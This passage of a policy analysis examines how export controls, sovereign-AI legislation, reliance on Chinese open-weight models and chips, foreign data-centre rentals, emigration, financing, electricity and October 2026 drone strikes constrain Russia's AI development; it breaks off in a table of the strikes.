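Smaller models also weaken the controls, because they can run on less powerful cards, which are easier to import than H100s. But these models are worse at the long, complicated tasks that make agents valuable. A Russian company can offer a small model to everyone or an excellent one to a few customers. With unrestricted access to chips, it could offer the excellent one to many more. The controls limit how widely Russia can use good models, even though they can't stop it from obtaining them.

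### The conflict with sovereign AI

The Russian government wants AI that doesn't depend on foreigners, but most of the country's AI products do. In March 2026 the Digital Development Ministry published a bill that would have created two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. To qualify for either, a developer would have had to carry out every stage of training in Russia, on Russian data and under the direction of Russian citizens and companies.

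The state oil company Rosneft called the requirement technically unworkable, saying that open sources don't contain enough Russian-language text and that nobody has built the necessary computing infrastructure, according to Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs* (2026). Several business associations added that no model in Russia met the criteria, because every developer used foreign components and open datasets.

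Rosneft was right about the data. Sberbank trained GigaChat 4 on 20 trillion tokens, and it's very doubtful that anyone could find that much good text of purely Russian origin. Rosneft's point about infrastructure is too strong, since Sberbank did train a large model from scratch, but it's fair for almost every other Russian company. Rosneft didn't mention sanctions, and a lack of infrastructure could just as well be due to a lack of money.

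The government gave way in a version of the bill circulated in June. It dropped the requirements for Russian data and Russian staff and contained no power to ban foreign models, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). Experts had warned that a ban would shut down working products, many of which ran on DeepSeek and other open models. A ban would also have cut Russian companies off from foreign models that sanctions had left available to them.

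The State Duma adopted the AI law on 8 July 2026. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that for a model to count as sovereign, a Russian company must develop it itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the starting parameters. A national model may incorporate foreign models if they have an open-source licence. Before Yandex released its new model, a source told the news outlet RBC that Sberbank's model would count as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

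Either status brings state support and easier access to data, and the government can require certain users to choose a model from one of the two categories. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, complained that the law would entrench Sberbank and Yandex as a monopoly. Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, but existing systems have until September 2032 to comply.

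Developers of sovereign and national models must still process users' requests in data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian companies. This makes the chip shortage more important, because developers cannot serve Russian customers with these models from countries where chips are easy to buy. Every approved model therefore adds to the demand for accelerators inside Russia.

### Depending on other people's models

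Russia's access to good models depends on companies that could stop providing them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), an October lecture, lists the most important open-weight releases since 2023, and all four from 2026 are Chinese. Alibaba already withholds the weights of some of its best models. According to Epoch AI's records, customers can use Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through Alibaba's own service. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that Qwen3-Max took three times as much compute as Qwen3-235B.

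Russian developers also rely heavily on one team at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. When core members of the team left in early 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* that it would be "a real tragedy" if the team disbanded. Alibaba has kept releasing Qwen models since then, but the departures show that the supply of free models can be at risk for reasons unrelated to Russia or sanctions.

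If all open releases stopped, the damage would be gradual, because nobody can take back a model that Russians have already downloaded. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the parameters on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. If closed models kept improving, the lag would continue to grow by a day each day. Russian companies using Kimi would be a year behind in about nine months, roughly as far behind as GigaChat 4 is now.

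Developers are unlikely to stop releasing open-weight models completely, because several Chinese companies release competing models and Amazon now does too. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Developers are more likely to withhold their largest models and release smaller ones, as Alibaba has done. Russia would then fall further behind but would still have access to new models.

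Companies that only adapt models also risk forgetting how to train them. Adapting a model teaches engineers a lot about fine-tuning and evaluation, but not how to choose an architecture, assemble trillions of tokens of text or rescue a large training run that has gone wrong, because the base model's developer has already done that work.

Yandex's return to training from scratch suggests that a strong company can keep or recover these skills. Yandex tested its choices of data, architecture and settings by training each version on 2 trillion tokens. Each version had 3 billion active parameters, so each test took about $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which a thousand H100s could finish in a day or two. Experiments on a model the size of GigaChat 4 would take about 14 times as much compute for the same number of tokens. Yandex has therefore shown that it can practise on small models using little compute,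 but not that it could train a very large one if the supply of Chinese models ended. T-Bank and MTS have much less experience of this kind.

A follower may still be right to accept the dependence. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, where much of the economic value is for a bank or a tax office. A company that waits a few months and downloads the finished model avoids paying for failed experiments. But the same article also identifies a risk that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training continuously on user feedback. No one can download that advantage until a developer publishes a model that has it.

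The state's needs differ from a company's. If Alibaba stops publishing its models, a bank can switch to its own, at some expense. An army or an intelligence service may want to be certain in advance that it can switch, and it also faces opponents with better models. This is a reasonable case for funding one domestic developer, such as Sberbank, as insurance, but not for every Russian company to train its own model.

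For everyone else, the money would probably do more good spent on inference. At the lowest Chinese black-market price, the $50 million to $70 million that GigaChat 4 reportedly cost would buy 1,600 to 2,240 accelerators, enough to run the basic service for ten million people on a downloaded model. At the Russian price for top servers, the same money would buy only 400 to 560, though they would be newer and faster.

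## Chinese chips and data centres abroad

Sberbank could avoid the higher prices in Russia by buying chips from a supplier able to sell to it openly, and in May 2026 it sought one in China. Gref went there during Putin's visit to Beijing and told state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, Bryanski reported for Reuters. Russian companies could also rent accelerators in a third country, which a decree Putin signed in November allows in some circumstances. By the end of that month, no Russian company had obtained an identifiable large cluster by either route.

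### Sberbank's talks and Huawei's order book

Gref did not say which chips he wanted, but they were most likely Huawei's Ascend 950 series, the most advanced made in China, though still behind Nvidia's H200. A person with knowledge of the discussions told Reuters that they were inconclusive, according to AsiaOne. The two sides may have disagreed only about price or delivery dates, so this does not show a refusal to sell. But in September Gref was still complaining about a lack of computing capacity, and Говорит Москва quoted him as fearing that Russia's lag would persist.

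Gref explained the lag by saying that Chinese companies have no such limits, the Russian business newspaper Kommersant reported. Those companies have far more compute than Sberbank, but they are short of it too. Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026) reported that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, the first chip in the series, that year. Mass production was due to begin in April, but full-scale deliveries were not due until the second half of the year.

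One customer could take most of them. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Ascend chips in 2026 after buying almost none the year before, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend AI* (2025). In March the 950PR cost 50,000 to 70,000 yuan, depending on its memory. By September the price had passed 80,000. At those prices, ByteDance's budget would buy

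$$\frac{4 \times 10^{10}}{80{,}000} = 500{,}000 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{4 \times 10^{10}}{50{,}000} = 800{,}000$$

chips. Some of the money probably went on other Ascend models, but Alibaba and Tencent were placing orders as well.

Huawei can't quickly make more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* attributes this to low yields at SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures the processors, and a production cycle of about eight months. If Sberbank had placed an order in May 2026 that needed new wafers, the chips would have been ready in January 2027.

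Memory is an even tighter limit. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, and Chinese chipmakers now pay several times the normal price on the grey market, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. The American controls on China also constrain Russia, because the HBM shortage limits how many chips Huawei can build and sell to Sberbank.

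*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei's flagship data centre at Horinger has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) projects that it will remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Huawei has plenty of uses for its chips at home, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that China's shortage will get worse as demand grows.

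Beijing has chosen to make the shortage worse in the short run. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were held in Hong Kong warehouses in early November because the government would not let them into mainland China, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). H200s calculate about as fast as H100s, and these would supply more computing power than all the 950PRs Huawei planned to ship in 2026. Chinese companies that can't get H200s must compete for Ascends instead, and Nvidia's later decision to stop selling H200s to China leaves them with even fewer alternatives.

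### How many Ascends Russia would need

Sberbank's needs are tiny beside Huawei's output, however. The 950PR performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second in eight-bit arithmetic, according to TrendForce, which is half the H100's speed. Its memory delivers 1.4 terabytes a second, against about 3.35 for the H100, and memory speed matters most when a model writes its answers. Applying those ratios to the earlier estimates gives the following:

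| Task | H100s | Ascend 950PRs | Share of Huawei's 2026 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model like GigaChat 4 in three months | 1,850 | 3,700 | 0.5% |
| Serve a basic assistant to ten million people | 1,450 | 3,500 | 0.5% |
| Serve the same people with long reasoning | 16,000 | 38,000 | 5% |

The 3,700 chips for training would cost about $44 million at 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) each, not counting servers and cables. Sberbank can afford that. Huawei's target for the year averages about 2,000 chips a day, so two days' output would be enough to supply the bank if Beijing wanted to help Putin.

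The shortage therefore can't fully explain why the talks were inconclusive. It left Huawei with no spare chips and no commercial reason to put Sberbank ahead of ByteDance, so someone in China would have had to decide that helping Russia was worth annoying a much larger customer. Apparently nobody had by November. The shortage better explains the last row of the table, since 38,000 chips would be a large order even for a Chinese internet company.

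Sberbank may also have wanted a different chip. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. The training version, the 950DT, has 144 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, and was not due until the last quarter of 2026. By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for it, which is more than the $31,250 that Chinese smugglers reportedly charged for a banned Nvidia chip. DeepSeek reportedly wants at least 160,000 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

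### The cost of leaving Nvidia's software

Even if the chips arrived, Sberbank's engineers would have to make GigaChat work on them. An AI laboratory writes most of its code in a general framework, which runs the arithmetic through small programs called kernels. Programmers tune each kernel to a particular type of chip. They use a programming system called CUDA for Nvidia's chips and its equivalent, CANN, for Huawei's.

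The common kernels exist for both. A laboratory that uses unusual methods has to rewrite its own kernels and check that the new versions give the same results, because a small numerical error repeated over trillions of tokens can ruin a training run. GigaChat uses several such methods, including eight-bit training and DeepSeek's technique for long texts. Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin said that CUDA had become the industry standard and that any alternative chip would struggle to set a new one (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*).

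Chinese companies with far more engineers have had the same trouble. Huawei struggled to sell them its previous chip, the 910C, in large numbers, and they prefer the 950PR partly because it is more compatible with CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will train on Western chips whenever they can get them. Developers can train on Chinese chips, but at extra cost.

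If the 950PR achieved 20 percent of its peak speed in training instead of the 34 percent that DeepSeek managed on Nvidia hardware, Sberbank would need 6,300 of the chips for the GigaChat 4 run instead of 3,700, and would pay about $75 million instead of $44 million. It would also lose months of engineers' time, which is probably the greater loss for a laboratory that is already behind.

This obstacle is shrinking. It is much smaller for inference, because a finished model needs fewer kinds of kernel and an error spoils one answer rather than the whole model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines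 whether that is technically plausible. If it is, Sberbank could eventually use the same methods, but it would still need the chips.

### No Russian accelerator

Russia has no domestic alternative. Its most advanced chipmaking programme aims to reach 65-nanometre production by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading manufacturers. In January 2026 Sberbank paid 27 billion roubles for 41.9 percent of Element, which makes roughly half of Russia's microelectronics. Element's products go mainly into weapons and industrial equipment, so the purchase did not give the bank a source of accelerators.

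The Russian state wants its own information systems and the country's critical infrastructure to run on "trusted" equipment, a category meant to keep out foreign technology. But on 12 October 2026 a government working group on AI data centres proposed allowing foreign accelerators in these systems because there are no domestic ones, CNews reported. The group also warned that foreign hardware may not work properly with Russian software. The Digital Development Ministry replied that every agency concerned would have to agree and that the systems must still meet cybersecurity requirements.

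The proposal would lift a Russian restriction on state agencies' use of accelerators but leave Western restrictions in place. The agencies would still have to find accelerators, and they would be bidding against Sberbank and Yandex for the same few machines.

### Whether Russia is becoming dependent on China

Allen Maggard, an analyst at the Washington security research group C4ADS, thinks Russia has little choice but to turn to China. He argues in the Tom's Hardware article *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own* that Russian weapons makers can still afford Western chips, but civilian technology companies can't afford enough of them to expand. Chinese hardware is the cheapest way for those companies to grow. He expects the two countries' electronics industries to become more open to each other on terms "probably skewed in China's favour".

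Russia's technology ties with China appear to extend beyond accelerators. The Russian company Tramplin Electronics sells a processor, Irtysh, whose design comes from China's Loongson, and Element has reportedly begun making chips in China for Chinese cars. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Sberbank described its work with China as setting common standards for sovereign AI, according to the newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta. Russian companies also rely on Chinese open-weight models.

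Russia's dependence on Chinese-made accelerators is still mostly a forecast. Russian customers mostly buy Nvidia products, often through Chinese dealers, so Russia depends on Chinese intermediaries but not on Chinese chipmakers.

China also has reasons to ration what it sells. Its own companies want every chip that Huawei can make, and its government cares more about self-sufficiency than about Russia. Mishel Kondi, also of C4ADS, points out that Beijing announced this goal in 2015, years before the American controls. Chinese banks also risk American sanctions if they handle payments for Sberbank. Huawei probably has less to fear because it has been under American restrictions since 2019.

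Moscow has doubts as well, and Maggard expects the Kremlin to resist giving up its sovereignty and to seek a joint technology bloc instead. But China doesn't need Russian chips or models, so Russia would have to offer something from outside the industry, such as energy or political support. It would suit Beijing quite well to sell enough chips for Sberbank to keep training, but so few that it would have to ask for more. A modest sale like this seems more likely than a flat refusal or an unlimited supply.

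### The decree on foreign data centres

Russian companies could avoid the wait for Chinese chips by renting Nvidia chips in another country. On 2 November 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck several data centres in Russia, Putin signed a decree that allows the use of data centres abroad. Its main provision, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026), requires private data centres in Russia to set aside a tenth of their space and capacity for state needs.

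According to Kommersant's *Частные дата-центры обяжут выделить 10% мощностей под госнужды* (2026), private data centre owners can keep renting out the reserved 10% of their capacity until a government subcommission calls for it. They then have one day to hand it over to whichever Russian company or citizen needs it to keep an information service running, at a price capped by the subcommission. The subcommission can also authorise the temporary use of foreign capacity for the same purpose, but only if the Federal Security Service (FSB) agrees, according to the Russian technology publisher Open Systems.

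The decree is therefore a plan for emergencies. It would help a bank whose servers had burned down to move its payment system to Kazakhstan for a few months. Sberbank could try to use it for AI, perhaps by arguing that GigaChat is a service that must stay online, but the published descriptions do not mention training models. Sberbank and Yandex have not said publicly whether they will move anything abroad.

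An FSB permit doesn't oblige any foreign operator to accept a Russian customer, either. It may even deter some operators, since the FSB is under American sanctions and its approval would be an obvious warning sign to anyone checking where the customer came from.

Foreign data centres would also be more useful for training than for inference, because the Russian AI law restricts where sovereign and national models may run. Unless the subcommission made an exception, Sberbank could train the next GigaChat abroad but would have to run it in Russia.

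### What Freedom Holding's cluster could train

Kazakhstan is the most obvious place to rent computing power. It shares a long border and a customs union with Russia, and trade between them is approaching $30 billion a year (Kemelova, 2026, *Tokayev, Putin Focus on AI Cooperation as Bilateral Trade Nears $30 Billion*). President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin at Sberbank's AI Journey conference in November that Russian companies could rely on Kazakhstan's help. Kommersant reported that Gref also regularly visits the Kazakh capital to discuss AI with Tokayev.

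A month earlier, during a visit by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding had announced a $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub". Its founder, Timur Turlov, said the company was ordering a first cluster of up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. A standard B300 server holds eight accelerators, so 300 servers would hold 2,400.

Each B300 calculates about 2.25 times as fast as H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's, and by that measure the cluster would be worth about 5,400 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40 percent of its peak, it could complete a training run of

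$$C = 2{,}400 \times (2.25 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is more than three times the size of GigaChat 4's run and slightly less than GPT-4's. The cluster could repeat the GigaChat 4 run in about four weeks, but would need more than seven years to match Grok 4. It would be a very large improvement for Sberbank, but would not bring it near the frontier. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, renting the equivalent of the cluster for 90 days would cost about $23 million.

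No published source shows a Russian company using the cluster or reserving time on it. When Turlov spoke in October, he was still placing the order. He gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with the country, and he has a lot to lose by restoring them. Freedom Holding is a Nevada corporation listed on Nasdaq, so American sanctions bind it directly.

Kazakhstan is planning much larger sites. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* describes a data-centre complex in the coal town of Ekibastuz, where the government intends to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs at a cost of $10 billion. If those GPUs are at least as fast as the B300, 5 percent of them would provide more compute than 11,000 H100s, which is probably several years of Russian imports. A Russian tenant using that share could be hard to notice among the others.

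Kazakhstan has good reason to turn away a Russian customer who wants 2,000 chips, because it needs 100,000 American chips itself and hosting that customer would put that supply at risk. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s, and the first arrived late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Washington can refuse the next licence or attach conditions to it. Kazakhstan has joined both an American-led AI group, Pax Silica, and a Chinese-led one, but RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reports that Washington is hinting Kazakhstan may not be able to stay in both.

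### Who may rent to Russian customers

The law on renting compute has more gaps than the law on selling chips, and it is stricter on Russian customers than on Chinese ones. American export controls mainly cover the movement of goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department traditionally regarded renting out computing power as a service, so a customer in Moscow who logged in to a server in Almaty had not received an export. In May 2025 the department warned operators that they might need a licence if they knew a customer from a country under an American arms embargo would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Russia and China are both under such embargoes.

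Up to this point the two countries' customers are in the same position, but US Treasury sanctions, which cover services as well as goods, set them apart. Because the Treasury has frozen Sberbank's assets, no American company may rent GPUs to it or to any company in which Sberbank and other blocked owners together hold at least half. A Kazakh operator with no American connection is not bound by this ban, but the Treasury can sanction it for helping Sberbank. The Treasury can also cut a foreign bank off from the dollar system for processing a significant payment for Sberbank.

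Russian companies that are not on any list face fewer restrictions. Since September 2024 the Treasury has forbidden Americans to provide anyone in Russia with IT consultancy, or with cloud services for software that manages businesses or designs industrial products. That ban does not clearly cover bare accelerators on which customers run their own training programs. In November 2026 the United States brought foreign data centres under a new rule, but it is too early to tell how strictly officials will enforce it.

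Since November 2025, companies in the EU may not provide AI services or high-performance computing, including GPUs, to the Russian government or to companies established in Russia, even if those companies aren't on a sanctions list. The ban also covers indirect provision, so a European operator can't knowingly serve a Moscow company through that company's Kazakh subsidiary. The ban doesn't bind Kazakh operators. EU law has no equivalent ban for Chinese customers.

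The table compares the positions for ordinary civilian use, leaving aside the new American rule:

| Customer | American operator | EU operator | Kazakh operator without US or EU ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not directly forbidden, but risks US sanctions |
| Unlisted Russian company | Some cloud services forbidden, bare compute unclear | Forbidden | Generally allowed, unless the chip licence forbids it |
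| Unlisted Chinese company | Generally allowed | Generally allowed | Generally allowed, unless the chip licence forbids it |

Chinese companies have used this freedom on a scale that no Russian company is known to have approached. Alibaba, for example, rented Megaspeed's servers in Southeast Asia. A Russian company could most easily rent servers through a subsidiary or front company in Central Asia, where, according to Reuters, many Russian businesses operate without restrictions. Buying the chips through such a subsidiary would be harder, because the American licence requirement for advanced accelerators also depends on where the buyer is headquartered.

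Operators can enforce these rules only if they know who their customers are. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme for compute, similar to banks' identity checks, both to enforce the existing rules and to learn how companies evade them. Enforcement has to be faster for rented compute than for smuggled chips. Investigators who find an illegal server in Moscow can still cut off its spare parts, but a company that rents a cluster for three months needs it only until training is finished. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of GigaChat 4 takes up about 700 gigabytes, which the company could copy to Russia in less than ten minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

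## Emigration, money, power and war damage as other causes

A study by ITMO University in St Petersburg, summarised in Компьютерра's *Российские LLM закрепились в топе локальных задач* (2026), found that the United States has 660 times as much AI computing power as Russia. Much of that gap comes from causes that would remain without export controls. Even if Nvidia could sell to Sberbank, the engineers who left Russia in 2022 would still be gone, and Ukrainian drones could still reach the buildings housing the new chips.

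### Who left

The best measurement of the exodus of Russian programmers comes from *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022), which uses data from GitHub, a website where developers publish and share code. A census of very active GitHub users in February 2021, a year before the invasion, placed 15,543 of them in Russia. Wachs checked the locations on their profiles again in June and November 2022. For comparison, he did the same for 19,808 developers in ten other countries of central and eastern Europe.

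| Change since February 2021 | Russia, June 2022 | Russia, November 2022 | Comparison countries, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists a new country | 7.4% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Gives no location or an invalid one | 11.3% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| Deleted the profile | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Some developers move in any two years. Subtracting the rate in the comparison countries leaves 8.3 percent of Russian developers, or about 1,300 people, who moved and probably wouldn't have otherwise. If everyone who unexpectedly hid a location or deleted a profile had also left, the figure would be 20 percent. The lower figure is probably closer, because a freelancer in Moscow who wants foreign clients has a good reason to hide where he lives, or even to name another country. It is also close to the estimate of Russia's digital development minister, who had no reason to exaggerate and who said, according to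 Dobrynin, that about 100,000 specialists, a tenth of the IT workforce, left in 2022.

The people who left were better than average. They had made 418 code contributions each in 2019 and 2020, against 301 for those who stayed, and they had 3.6 collaborators on average against 1.4. Wachs also tested how much the others depended on them. He linked any two Russian developers who had worked on the same project, removed everyone who had moved abroad, and measured how badly the network broke up:

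$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N} \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of developers and $p_i$ is the share of them in the $i$-th connected group. $H$ is near 0 when almost everyone belongs to one group and near 1 when the network has split into many small ones. Wachs then removed the same number of developers at random, a thousand times. Removing the real emigrants broke up the network more than random removal did, by 5.6 standard deviations.

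Most of these developers don't work on AI, and there is less evidence about those who do. Many of the specialists behind Kandinsky, Sberbank's image generator, had left by the time it came out in the summer of 2022. One of them joked to Dobrynin's source that nearly all of Russia's best people in image generation had ended up in one rented apartment in Yerevan. That was only a joke, but the field may have had just a few dozen leading people, so a single laboratory can lose most of its experts even if the country loses only a tenth of its programmers.

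Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) estimated that as many as 2,500 scientists left Russia in the first two years of the war, based on ORCID, a register in which researchers list their employers. About 1,600 had moved to a foreign institution, and 900 had dropped their Russian affiliation and given another country of residence, according to The Moscow Times' *At Least 2.5K Scholars Left Russia Since Ukraine Invasion* (2024). The total omits anyone who doesn't use ORCID or who left without updating their record.

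*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding 2026) tracked 887,624 scholars with Russian affiliations through their publications and found significant emigration after both 2014 and 2022. The method is much better suited to 2014. Ding counts scholars as "departed" only if they published exclusively from foreign institutions from 2014 onwards, so a physicist who published from Moscow in 2018 and from Berlin in 2023 is left out. The data also end in 2023, so the model estimates both a jump and a new trend from two annual figures, and a jump and a trend can be fitted to any two figures. Ding also cites a more useful estimate by Lovakov, that Russia has been losing about 0.8 percent of its active researchers a year, net of arrivals.

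### Whether the loss has lasted

Wachs's data end in November 2022, and some of those who left have since returned. Orlova (2026), in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, describes a "brain drain with a return ticket", in which skilled people keep leaving because of political pressure, but many then run into visa rules, security checks and a shortage of jobs in the West. A count of returning AI researchers would be very useful here, but I know of no reliable one.

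Orlova, who runs T-invariant, a website for Russian scholars at home and in exile, concludes that isolation has badly damaged the humanities but has not weakened the natural sciences or technology. Her conclusion is more believable because she does not support the Kremlin. China replaced much of what the West withdrew. By 2026 Chinese colleagues accounted for 22 percent of joint publications, the largest share of any country. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) has signed over 35 agreements since 2022, some of them on AI, and more than 160 joint Russian-Chinese degree programmes are running, although signing an agreement is much easier than training an AI researcher.

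Publication counts look worse. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that Russian output in Web of Science, a large database of journals, fell dramatically after years of growth. Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* reports that joint papers with the United States, Germany, Britain and Japan dropped sharply in 2022, while those with China and India kept growing. These figures cover all of science. The loss of journals probably hurt AI less than most fields, because AI researchers usually post their papers online for free.

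Conferences matter more than journals in AI. Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow, counts more than 300 papers by its researchers at leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2026. That is a respectable number for one university and shows that a serious research group survived, but without a yearly breakdown it is unclear whether the group has grown or shrunk since the invasion.

### Why they left, and what the chip shortage added

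Opposition to the war, fear of conscription and the collapse of ordinary business with the West explain the departures much better than a shortage of accelerators. Two thirds of the moves that Wachs found by November 2022 were already visible in June, four months after the invasion. Sberbank's and Yandex's supercomputers were still nearly new then, so hardly anyone can have left for lack of hardware. Between June and November, the period in which Russia announced its military mobilisation, the share listing a new country rose by another 3.7 percentage points, against 0.5 in the comparison countries.

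The loss of foreign collaboration probably mattered more to academics. Novaya Gazeta Europe mentions the isolation of Russian institutes, the state's monitoring of scientists' foreign contacts and a series of treason cases against physicists. Science|Business also cites restrictions on visas, flights and money. Western governments caused part of this isolation, since the US Treasury sanctioned Skoltech and MIPT in August 2022. Those sanctions are separate from the chip ban and would still apply if Nvidia could sell to Russia.

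AI researchers were not asked in any of these studies whether a lack of computing power made them leave, but it may well have done so for those who left after 2022. A researcher who can run one large experiment a month in Moscow and ten in London has a strong professional reason to move. These departures then make the chips that remain in Russia less productive. If a weaker team gets 25 percent of peak speed from its chips instead of DeepSeek's 34 percent, its 3,000 accelerators do the work of about 2,200.

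The chip shortage also slows the training of replacements. A university can teach the mathematics of AI without a large cluster, but engineers learn to rescue a failing thousand-chip training run mainly by working on runs of that size. Russia has raised salaries and opened research centres in Kazan and Novosibirsk, which Dobrynin calls a drop in the ocean. Because the shortages of chips and engineers worsen each other, it's impossible to say exactly how much of the damage each causes. Freely sold chips would not bring back the Kandinsky team, but they would restore some of the lost productivity and perhaps persuade some people to stay.

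### Money

Russian businesses spent 257 billion roubles (about $3.1 billion) on generative AI in 2025, according to Компьютерра. Four American companies plan to spend more than 200 times as much on capital projects in 2026. The American figure also covers warehouses and ordinary servers, but that can't explain such a large gap. A source close to Sberbank's AI team told Dobrynin in early 2025 that the bank had accumulated about 9,000 GPUs since the invasion. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024 alone. Dobrynin couldn't confirm the Sberbank number, and the source didn't specify the models, so it may include many weaker cards.

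Sanctions made money scarcer too. In March 2022 the historian Chris Miller told Fortune (2022) that AI would spread more slowly through the Russian economy because companies would have less to spend. Borrowing has also been expensive. The Bank of Russia held its key interest rate at 21 percent from October 2024 to June 2025, and the rate was still 16 percent at the end of 2025.

The effect on the price of a cluster is easy to estimate. A company that borrows $P$ at an annual rate $r$ and repays it in $n$ equal yearly payments pays

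$$A = \frac{P \times r}{1 - (1 + r)^{-n}}$$

each year. On a four-year loan of $50 million, that comes to $19.3 million a year at 20 percent and $14.4 million at 6 percent. The Russian borrower pays about a third more for the same chips. Inflation reduces the real difference, because it shrinks the value of later payments in roubles. Parallel import, by contrast, doubles the cost of hardware, according to Компьютерра. For a company that can get a loan at all, the controls therefore add more to the bill than the interest does.

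Many companies can't get a loan to buy AI hardware. In 2026 the industry asked the government for subsidised loans and leasing for it, which suggests that money is an obstacle for firms smaller than Sberbank. Export controls make borrowing harder, because a bank that lends against a server wants to be able to sell it if the borrower defaults, and a server with no valid warranty is poor collateral.

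Sberbank, by contrast, could surely have bought more accelerators if someone had been willing to sell them. It paid 27 billion roubles for its stake in the chipmaker Element, which doesn't make accelerators. At the lowest Chinese black-market price, that money would have bought about 10,000 accelerators.

Frontier models are harder to afford. Matching Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take 160,000 H100s, which at $30,000 each would cost $4.8 billion, or 400 billion roubles. That is 1.5 times what all Russian businesses spent on generative AI in 2025, and the resulting model would rival only the best of July 2025.

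### Electricity

At AI Journey, Putin listed electricity first among the bottlenecks and said overcoming them would take "new, massive investments", according to AsiaOne. He was talking about the technological race in general, and a president has reasons to stress problems that his government can spend money on. But The Moscow Times reports that the industry had already been struggling to find electricity as well as chips.

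At its present size, Russian AI doesn't need much power. Three thousand H100s use about 4 megawatts. Even the 160,000 needed to match Grok 4 would use roughly 190 megawatts, less than 0.2 percent of what Russian power stations produce on average. Getting that much power to one building is harder. A new substation and transmission line can take years, and some regions have no spare power. In January 2025 the government banned cryptocurrency mining in about ten regions because of local shortages.

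Companies can partly avoid the queue by building next to a power station. Sberbank put its AI hub in Balakovo, a town on the Volga with a four-reactor nuclear plant. Electricity therefore hardly limits a company that wants a few thousand accelerators, but it would soon limit one that wanted a hundred thousand. If chips were freely traded, companies would reach that limit sooner.

### The October 2026 strikes

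Ukrainian drones hit five data centres in eleven days. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives the dates and owners.

| Date | Place | Owner or main user |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex (two of its three supercomputers) |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex (the third supercomputer) |
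| 14 October | Balakovo | Sberbank (its AI hub) |
| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte |

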